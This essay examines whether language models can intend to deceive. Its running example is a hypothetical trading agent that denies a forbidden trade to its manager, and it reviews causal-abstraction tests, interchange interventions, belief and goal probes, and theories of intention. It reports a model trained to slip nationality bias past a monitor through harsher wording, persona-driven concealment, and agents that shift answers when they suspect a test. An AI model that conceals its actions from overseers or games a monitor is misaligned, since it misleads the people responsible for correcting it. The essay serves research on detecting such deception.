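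A property programs for an effect in this way when its presence ensures, or at least makes probable, that some efficacious property is present to produce the effect. The programming property does not produce the efficacious one, and it is not a second cause of the effect. If the trading agent's intent programs for the denial, it explains the denial because it ensured that the network would be in some state that leads to "No". We learn that other states would also have led to a denial, which we couldn't learn from a record of the actual activations. The explanation remains good even if Kim was right that the intent is not itself efficacious. By contrast, List and Menzies would count the intent, and not its exact realizer, as the cause, and Woodward could accept both as causes.

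Program explanation keeps the intent's role in explanation but gives up its role as a cause. As with Block's drainage objection, though, the same may be true of most mechanistic explanations. If only the lowest-level properties are efficacious, then an explanation that cites a dozen attention heads is a program explanation too. The intent's lack of efficacy would then be no reason to prefer the attention heads. Weslake makes the related point that attempts to reserve causation for physical properties, if they succeed, count against interventionism in general.

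## Causal abstraction as a test of coarse descriptions

Anyone who explains the trading agent's denial by its intent assumes that the network's activation patterns fall into groups, such as those that are set to conceal and those that aren't, and that the groups behave as the explanation implies. This was true by stipulation in the example with eight patterns, but researchers have to test it in a real network. With causal abstraction, they change something inside the network, make the matching change in a much simpler causal model, and check whether the two still agree.

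### Models and interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we start from the inputs and compute the remaining variables in order.

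Their main example is a small circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs stand in the same relation. The inputs, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, which happens when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use versions of this task to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

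The simplest kind of intervention, a hard intervention, replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B₂ to 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C depends only on B₁.

A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms are given by its weights. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can already explain everything a network does in terms of its weights and activations. The open question is when a simple algorithm faithfully describes the network.

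### Translating before or after the run

Call the network L, for low-level, and the simple model H, for high-level. To compare them we need two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the simple model. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

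τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the simple model. If the results always match, the two models agree about what actually happens and what would happen under each of these interventions.

Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets, and a map from the values of that set to the values of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no set. According to *Causal Abstraction*, we can build any such alignment from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. We merge values when we count scarlet and burgundy as red, and the paper connects this operation to Yablo's bird and to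 proportionality.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues design a small network by hand so that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of it. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The network's inputs, x₁ to x₄, are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

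If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1 and the other is 0. So the sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 when it matches, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ is the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

k₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), k₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), k₃ = d₁, k₄ = d₂,

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The example needs the minus signs in the last two places. It fails with the published weights, which have +0.99 there, but the larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts these terms.

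| Input pairs | k₁ + k₂ | k₃ + k₄ | Before the final ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One matches, one differs | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both differ | 0 | 2 | −1.98 | 0 |

An output of at most 0 therefore means "same relation". To align the network with the circuit, we match each input x with the corresponding A. We match h₁ and h₂ with B₁, which is 1 if h₁ = h₂, and h₃ and h₄ with B₂, which is 1 if h₃ = h₄. We match y with C, which is 1 if y is at most 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

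On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. Suppose we intervene on the network by setting h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1, as if the first pair had been (0, 1). Then d₁ and d₂ are both 1, the value before the final ReLU is −1.98, and y is 0, which translates to C = 1. The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0, so C is 1, which agrees with the network's result.

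Setting h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0 would have had the same effect, because the later layer uses only their sum. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both realize "the first pair differs", and which one is present makes no difference to later computation. This is an example of Woodward's conditional irrelevance that can be checked by calculation.

The agreement has limits. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1, but we could force them to be. Our rule would then classify the pair as matching because the values are equal, but the later layer would receive d₁ = 2 and treat the pair as different. The map has to leave such states undefined. The network also depends on its inputs being 0 or 1. If one pair could differ by 1 and the other by 0.001, y would be about 0.008, and the network would wrongly report two different relations.

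Steering a language model carries a similar risk. Adding a large enough vector can produce activations that no text would produce, and these may not correspond to any state of the simple model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses edits whose size researchers can compare with the natural shifts from copying activations between runs.

### Swapping activations between runs

The usual test of an abstraction is an interchange intervention, which copies activations from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input. This is activation patching, except that the simple model predicts what the output should be. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions in which the network's output matches the prediction.

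The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 pairs of base and source. We can swap either B₁ or B₂ in each pair, which makes 512 swaps. The network's output matches the circuit's in all of them, so its accuracy is 100%. This score should be compared with a baseline. If we had matched B₁ with a part of the network that had no influence on the output, swapping B₁ would never change the network's answer. The network would still be right half of the time, because half of the swaps leave the value of B₁ unchanged.

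The test is more demanding when the simple model predicts an output that neither run would give. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked the model what one character believes a container holds. They hypothesized that the model tracks whether each character, container and drink came first or second, and that it answers by working out the position of the correct drink and using that position to retrieve the word.

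In one case, the right answer was "coffee" in the base story and "tea" in the source story. A swap that carried over the word itself should make the model answer "tea", while one that carried over only the position should make it answer "beer", the word at that position in the base story. Prakash and colleagues made the swap at the last token before the answer, on 80 cases. After layer 56 the word carried over in every case. Between layers 34 and 52 the model consistently gave the equivalent of "beer". It's hard to see how merely leaking the source run's answer could produce this result. However, the experiment concerns the beliefs of characters in a story and doesn't test what the model itself believes.

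A hypothesis can also fail the test. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) examined whether a model solves two-step problems by computing an intermediate state and then applying the second step to it. In one example, the base problem has an intermediate value of 2, and its second step adds 3. The source problem has an intermediate value of 12 and a final answer of 11. Replacing the base problem's intermediate value with the source's would give 12 + 3 = 15. None of 384 swaps, made on 16 pairs of problems, produced the predicted answer, though the swaps had some effect. An experimenter who checked only whether the output changed might have counted some of them as successes.

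### Redrawing the variables

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. *Causal Abstraction* gives a simple example in which two activations encode two binary inputs in coordinates rotated by 20°. The inputs (1, 0) become roughly (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) become roughly (0.34, 0.94). Each activation depends on both inputs, but rotating the coordinates back gives each input its own axis.

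A translation is a one-to-one redescription of this kind, so it loses no information. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of L. Geiger and colleagues propose that this is what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Their definition depends on which translations are permitted. These might be only rotations, all linear functions, or any function at all.

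Rotations are enough for the task of comparing pairs. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and could not match the circuit's variables with sets of the network's neurons, but they could after rotating a hidden layer. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which performs swaps in the rotated coordinates and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs fit the simple model's predictions as closely as possible.

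Other translations are more suspicious. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit in which a variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing else. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. If we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, each state of the second circuit corresponds to exactly one state of the first. Under this translation the second circuit implements the first, even though it doesn't seem to compare each pair and then combine the results.

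We can detect the trick from the interventions it requires. To set B₁ to 0, we have to change D₁, which affects nothing, and also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair.

The trading agent could be like the second circuit. Its activations might contain a record that it is concealing something, but nothing uses that record, and a separate pathway produces "No" directly from the manager's question. If we put few enough restrictions on the translation, we could still describe this as an intent that causes a denial.

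### Any algorithm, almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If we allow any one-to-one mapping of each layer's activations, then under fairly weak assumptions every network implements every algorithm for the task it performs, as judged by interchange interventions. The assumptions are as follows:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
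- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Intuitively, the result holds because a layer's activations still determine the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from them, work out what the algorithm would do, and then select activations that make the rest of the network produce the required output. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to contain the information about the input.

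Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that older theories made it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation, because they required little more than a mapping between two sequences of states. Philosophers usually replied by requiring that the mapping also respect causes and counterfactuals. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement doesn't help much unless we also restrict the mappings.

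Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can often find such mappings in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names occur and uses it to select the right name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on the Pythia models, a family of small language models, using neural networks as the mappings. These mappings reached perfect accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. On a small network for the pair-comparison task, the most complex mapping reached over 80% accuracy with random weights.

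As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the name task, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas the most complex mapping was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the view that the linear mappings found the real variable, but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

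Flexible mappings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to confirm an intent by causal abstraction alone. If the mapping is flexible enough, a network with random weights might pass a test for "set to conceal". A high score is evidence about the network only to the extent that the mapping couldn't have produced the score by itself.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that a pure interventionist has no grounds to object to the strange implementations, because someone who has the mapping can control the network exactly as the algorithm prescribes and answer every what-if question posed in the algorithm's terms. They conclude that a true claim about implementation may still explain very little.

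In their view, good explanations help us with cases we haven't seen. We observe only a small sample of a system's behavior, and we often want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. The task is usually open-ended too. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the explanation was wrong, or at least that it applied only to a narrow range of cases.

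An algorithm can support such predictions only if new inputs lead the network to set the right variables. This is plausible if the variables correspond to states that the network's later layers use, but much less plausible if they exist only because of an elaborate mapping. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this, since accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit the mapping. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping will work on other data.

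I think of this reply as moving the burden from definition to evidence, which is where it belongs.

We can also test whether the variables found by causal abstraction help predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They used five tasks: completing sentences with the right name, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. For each task they made two unfamiliar versions by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency format, the language of the names or the wording of the prompt. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, for example from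 98% to 83% when the names were in another language.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a simple causal model of the task and the activations that hold the causal model's key variable. For the price task, the causal model checks whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. The researchers copy the variable's activations from a new prompt into several runs on familiar prompts that the AI model got right. If those runs give the answers the causal model predicts, the AI model has probably computed the variable correctly for the new prompt, and the method predicts that it will answer that prompt correctly.

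Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of baseline. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to tell correct from incorrect answers using activations chosen without regard to their causal role, such as those at the last token of the prompt. They scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

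| Prompts | Confidence in first tokens | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

The probe did best on familiar price prompts, but it did no better than the confidence score when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation's performance dropped much less. It was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over the earlier methods.

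The advantage depends on having a good simple model. On familiar exam questions, which range from law to abstract algebra and share little beyond their multiple-choice format, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Interchange accuracy and predictive value rose together up to a point, but some early-layer activations had strong causal effects and still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

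These results give limited support to Geiger and colleagues' reply by showing that variables with a tested causal role can carry over to new cases better than variables that merely correlate with success. But the tasks have right answers and fairly obvious algorithms, and the method predicts only whether the model will be correct. Huang and colleagues also used only linear mappings, so their results don't show how non-linear ones would have performed.

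### What an intent variable would have to do

To put the trading agent's intent through the same test, we need a simple causal model in which the intent is a variable. It could have two values, "set to conceal" and "not set to conceal", and depend on whether the agent made the purchase and whether the firm forbids it. A second variable records whether the manager already has the tip. Together they predict what the agent does:

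| Agent's state | Manager has the tip? | Asked whether it knew about the merger | Asked for a summary of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to conceal | No | Denies it | Omits the purchase |
| Set to conceal | Yes | Gives an excuse | Omits the purchase |
| Not set to conceal | Yes or no | Admits it | Includes the purchase |

The values must be defined independently of the answers, or "set to conceal" would only mean "about to deny". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a candidate definition from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To apply it, we suppose that the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does. If the agent would have been just as content to answer "Yes" had the manager been certain to remain ignorant, then it denied the trade to keep the manager ignorant.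 This definition concerns the agent's choices and does not specify which activations, if any, correspond to the intent.

Researchers would then have to find those activations and fix the mapping before the main test. They might choose a layer and a linear mapping, fit the mapping on denials alone, and then test it unchanged on summaries and excuses, or on an agent in a different job that has broken a different rule. If they fitted a new mapping for each behavior, success would show little, for the reasons Sutter and colleagues give. They should also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If "set to conceal" scores well there too, the mapping is too powerful.

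The most informative swaps would be those that should produce an answer found in neither run, like "beer" in the story about drinks. In the base run, the firm allows such trades and the manager has read the tip aloud, so the agent admits that it knew. In the source run, the firm forbids them and the manager has not seen the tip, so the agent denies it. Suppose we copy only the activations for "set to conceal" from the source run into the base run. The simple model predicts an excuse. If the activations stood for a disposition to deny, we would expect a flat "No".

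This test could therefore separate an intent from the artificial grouping "disposed to deny", which was hard to exclude using proportionality. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might lack the intent, it might have one that a linear mapping can't pick out, or the simple model might be wrong about what the intent leads to. A critic could also accept a perfect score but still call the variable a "concealment mode" rather than an intent, because nothing in the test refers to minds.

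### Attempts with beliefs, goals and deception

Some work from 2026 meets parts of this standard. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) covers the widest range of behavior. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number could represent a model's degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. Each model gave 16 responses per case. In some it stated how likely something was, and in others it made decisions, including bets and choices in which one kind of error was worse than the other.

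Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden belief z between 0 and 1, which affects decisions through the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The condition on β ensures that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for ways of framing a decision, and for whole subject areas, that had played no part in fitting the formula. Allowing a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

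This is good evidence that "belief" can be a useful coarse variable. It has defined values and a simple relation to many kinds of behavior, and it extends to new cases. But Smolin and Wilder studied only outputs. They didn't look for z in the activations or intervene on it, so the responses might agree because several separate mechanisms respond to the same facts about a case. They also found that a belief depends partly on the particular run. When a model reasoned about the same case several times, the reasoning text it produced accounted for about half of the variation in its later probability estimates.

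*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it navigated a grid. The model's activations encoded its own location and the goal's, and before it began to reason they also contained information about longer plans. But simple activation patching did not reliably change what the agent did, so a causal effect of the encoded goal on its behavior has not yet been established.

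*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies interchange interventions to a robot's choice of target, using a simple model that separates which object the robot selects from where it reaches. In one case, copying the object variable from another run should send the arm to a banana on the right, while copying the location variable should leave it reaching to the left. Because these predictions differ, the experiment can show whether a given representation determines the object or the location. The experiment has the right form for a test of goals, although selecting a banana is a much simpler aim than keeping information from a manager.

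A desire variable is easier to find in a network designed to have one. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a network with separate channels for the beliefs and desires of people whose movements it predicts. Because the architecture separates the two, the researchers could replace a desire to attend class with a typical desire for food while holding the belief channel fixed. The network's predictions then shifted towards places that serve food. However, these are the desires of the people the network observes rather than the network's own, and a general-purpose language model has no such labelled channel.

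For deception, the evidence does not establish an intent that belongs to the model. Shkolnikov reports that the recipient's knowledge and the persona and objectives in the prompt all causally affect a model's preference for deceptive answers. But checks on whether the model represented the payoff as intended failed in the conditions that mattered. A profit-maximizing persona also kept increasing concealment when concealment worked against its stated objective, which we would not expect if a single variable for that objective controlled the behavior.

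## What makes it correct to say that a model intends something

A critic could accept that a variable called "set to conceal" passes every test of causal abstraction and still deny that the trading agent intends anything. To answer the critic, we need to say what would make it true that the agent meant to hide the trade. Interpretationists say it is true if attributing the intent is the best way to predict what the agent does. Representationalists say the agent must have an internal state that represents the outcome and functions as an intention. Some computer scientists instead ask whether the agent would still have had a reason to make its choice if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it chose. These accounts can imply different answers for the same agent, and they differ in what an intent would add to an explanation.

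### Patterns in behavior

The best-known interpretationist, Daniel Dennett, called his method the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do what would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett held that if these predictions are reliable for a wide range of behavior, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

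This can sound like calling a useful fiction true. In a 1991 paper, *Real Patterns*, Dennett replied that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is a picture of black and white stripes with random noise. Suppose the picture has 900 dots and noise has flipped each one with probability q. Copying it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Someone who has noticed the stripes can describe them briefly and then list the exceptions, which takes about

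900 × (−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)) bits.

Specifying which dots were flipped takes 73 bits if noise has flipped 1% of them, 422 bits at 10% and 730 bits at 25%. At 50% it takes 900 bits, so the stripes no longer save any bits and there is no pattern left.

The same calculation applies to the trading agent. Suppose an auditor knows the circumstances of 900 occasions on which the agent could either disclose or conceal something, and that it did each about half the time. If "it conceals trades that break the rules, unless the manager already knows" is right about 90% of the occasions, the auditor can store the agent's choices as that sentence plus 422 bits of exceptions, instead of 900 bits. The auditor can also use the sentence to predict what the agent will do next. "It tends to answer 'No' to accusations" would save fewer bits, because it doesn't cover summaries or excuses.

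Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords move when placing an order. But if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they would have missed something real. A complete list of the agent's activations can leave out the same kind of fact.

For an interpretationist, attributing an intent helps predict what the agent will do and generalizes across situations. "It meant to hide the trade" fits the denial into a pattern of things the agent does and would do, but doesn't identify a separate event in the network that produced the denial. There may also be more than one such pattern. Two observers could attribute different intents and mispredict different actions, yet compress the agent's behavior about equally well. Dennett accepted that there might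 then be no further fact about which of them was right.

### One denial, three interpretations

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts a version of Dennett's view and explains why it is hard to apply to language models. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often guess the third. Since a language model's drives are uncertain, we are sure only of the action, and several combinations of belief and desire may fit it. At least three fit the trading agent's "No":

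| What the agent believes | What it wants | If the manager reads the tip aloud | If the manager says that any role-play is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager doesn't know about the tip | To keep the manager from finding out | Gives an excuse | Keeps denying it |
| It didn't know about the merger, because it lost track of the message | To answer truthfully | Corrects itself | Keeps denying it |
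| The exchange is a story about a dishonest trader | To play the part well | Gives an excuse | Admits that it knew |

Together, the two tests separate all three interpretations, which neither does alone. This works only if the agent's beliefs stay the same while we change the circumstances, and a language model's beliefs may not. In one experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, and the researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed its beliefs about its own identity. But when they gave it characters from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring lying, it almost always returned to its usual identity once told it could stop role-playing. So a prompt can change what a model believes or just get it to play a role, and researchers may not know which has happened.

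The trading agent's purchase gives us something besides its assertions to go on, but only if the agent takes the purchase to be real.

Deceptive behavior can also be regular without being strategic. The paper borrows a classification from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened, and a dog may have learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. We could test whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by seeing whether it changes tactics when its owner is obviously sceptical.

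Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It could have been planning to get past the monitor, but the researchers think it more likely that it had learned a reflex. An interpretationist can agree if "it describes these applicants more critically" predicts the summaries as well as any plan does, because attributing a plan would not improve the prediction.

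### Intents as internal states

Imagine a program that stores a language model's answers to a huge number of prompts and looks them up. We could predict its answers by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, but the lies among them would share no internal cause. Representationalists would say that the program intends nothing, because intending requires an internal state with the right content and role.

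*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a research program for finding such states. A propositional attitude, such as a belief, desire or intention, is a relation to a proposition, such as "the manager knows about the tip". Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a model isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to find the model's attitude, since the model might believe the proposition, want it to be true, or merely be supposing it. For example, "The manager won't find out about the tip" could be the trading agent's goal or its forecast.

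Chalmers takes the task from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, desires and means. For an AI model, the starting point is its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers's goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In Chalmers's format, a log for the trading agent might include:

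- Judgment (credence 0.95): the purchase broke the firm's rule.
- Goal: the manager doesn't find out about the tip.
- Judgment (credence 0.8): if I answer "No", the manager won't find out.
- Action: answer "No".

The log could also record which attitudes led to which others, and which mechanisms were responsible for each. Unlike an interpretation of behavior, an intent-level explanation based on representationalism would then summarize part of the mechanism, and we could check it by changing the states it names.

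Nobody can yet produce such a log reliably. Most current methods test for propositions that researchers have chosen in advance, and they mostly concern belief or knowledge. There is no complete theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers notes that most theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with), use (what the state leads the system to do), or both. Use seems more important for goals. If the agent wants the manager not to find out, that desire needn't correlate with whether the manager finds out. A probe, which detects correlations, therefore seems better suited to finding the agent's beliefs than its goals.

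### Representation without stable aims

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models have internal representations, but that it remains open whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. It considers five conditions from theories of representation. To count as representations, a model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect behavior, support sensible reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and come from a process of selection such as training.

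Their main example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers then edited the activations to check that the model uses this information, and its moves changed to fit the edited board.

The doubt about action comes from instability. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies, one of which is that each session contains a separate agent with its own goals. The agent playing chess in one session would then have no interest in the poetry that the same model wrote the day before. Likewise, the trading agent could have meant to hide the trade, but this would tell us little about what the model will do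 in another session.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains all the different behavior, and that some of its inconsistent statements are lies. Such a goal would let us predict the model's behavior across sessions. But this reply could also explain away almost any inconsistency, so it needs independent evidence that the model believed something other than what it said.

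Intentions may require still more. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe five conditions that the philosopher Iwan Williams draws from Michael Bratman's theory of planning:

- Directive function: the state has the function of making the world match its content.
- Temporal distality: it can concern outcomes well in the future.
- Abstraction: there can be many ways to fulfil it, as there are many ways to keep a manager from finding out.
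- Commitment: it fits with the agent's other intentions, is fairly stable, and tends to end deliberation.
- Planning: it is a central part of the agent's plans.

Williams examined internal states that represent a task or affect which words a model produces. He found some support for the first three conditions, but less for commitment and planning. For example, when a model had settled on "hat" as the rhyme for a couplet, the alternative "cat" still influenced how the model completed the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan also keep a Plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out Plan A.

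By these conditions, a state that appears only when the manager asks the question and disappears after the word "No" would be a poor candidate for an intention. A better candidate would form around the time of the purchase, last until the manager asks, and also affect the agent's summaries.

### The missing map from intents to algorithms

Representationalists may be looking for something that has no simple location. Nobody has shown in general how intent-level descriptions map onto descriptions of a network's algorithms. In the simplest case, one variable would correspond to one intent, much as a direction in activation space can control refusal. But an intent to deceive might consist of several simpler states, such as a record of what the manager knows and a prediction of how the manager will react, each with its own mechanism. Several mechanisms might also each be able to implement the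 intent alone.

The hardest case is tacit intent, which shows up as a regularity in behavior but has no common cause inside the network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect them, but the program needn't contain anything that stands for a discovered attack, since each one results from the search. The paper says language models probably don't work in exactly this way, but the example shows that such a system is possible.

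If the trading agent's intent is tacit, looking for it among the activations would be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who is shown a university's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. An interpretationist could still say that the agent intends to hide the trade, but a strict representationalist would have to deny it. The intent would still help us predict what the agent does, but researchers couldn't remove it by switching off a single feature, and a probe might have nothing to detect.

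### Intending as acting for a reason

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention without saying what kind of state it is. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if another choice would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still have a reason if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

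Suppose the trading agent gains 10 units of value if the manager stays unaware of the tip, and loses 1 for saying something false. Answering "No" keeps the manager unaware and also puts a false statement in the firm's records. The table shows what happens when we guarantee one of these outcomes even if the agent answers "Yes".

| Outcome guaranteed if the agent answers "Yes" | Value of "Yes" | Value of "No" | Does the agent intend the outcome? |
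|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | |
| The manager stays unaware | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| The records contain a false statement | 0 | 9 | No |

The result is different for an agent that has learned to value only the word "No". If "No" is worth 1 to it and everything else is worth 0, it still prefers "No" to "Yes" when the manager is guaranteed to stay unaware. This agent therefore doesn't intend to keep the manager unaware, even though its denial has that effect.

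Two refinements cover agents that act for several reasons at once and outcomes that come about by luck. Suppose the denial keeps the manager unaware and separately preserves the agent's access to the market, and each outcome is worth 3. Lying still subtracts 1, so "No" is worth 5. If only one outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent said, "Yes" would be worth 3 and the agent would still say "No". If both were guaranteed, "Yes" would be worth 6 and the agent would switch, so it intends both. As for luck, if the manager never opens the agent's reply, the manager would have stayed unaware whatever the reply said, so the agent didn't intentionally keep the manager unaware.

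In simplified notation, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y as it would be under π in circumstances W].

Here U is the agent's utility, E is its expected value, π is the policy the agent follows, and π′ is an alternative. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which we guarantee them. Neither set may contain anything unnecessary, which excludes side effects and lucky results.

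The subjective version of the definition requires us to calculate these values using the agent's own picture of the world, which we usually don't know. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version, in which an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes policy only when doing so makes it strictly better off.

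They tried the behavioral version on GPT-4. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said the word but carried on if the user said "apple" instead, so by their definition it intended the user to say "banana". In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused to translate them when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. But mentioning C-4 may have made it recognize what the text was about, or prioritize avoiding harm over being helpful.

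The same problem could arise with the trading agent. We could tell it that a fault will delete its answer before anyone reads it and that nobody will review the trade. If it then answered "Yes", this would be evidence that it had denied the trade to keep the manager unaware. But the message might also make the agent suspect a test, and it could change its answer for that reason instead.

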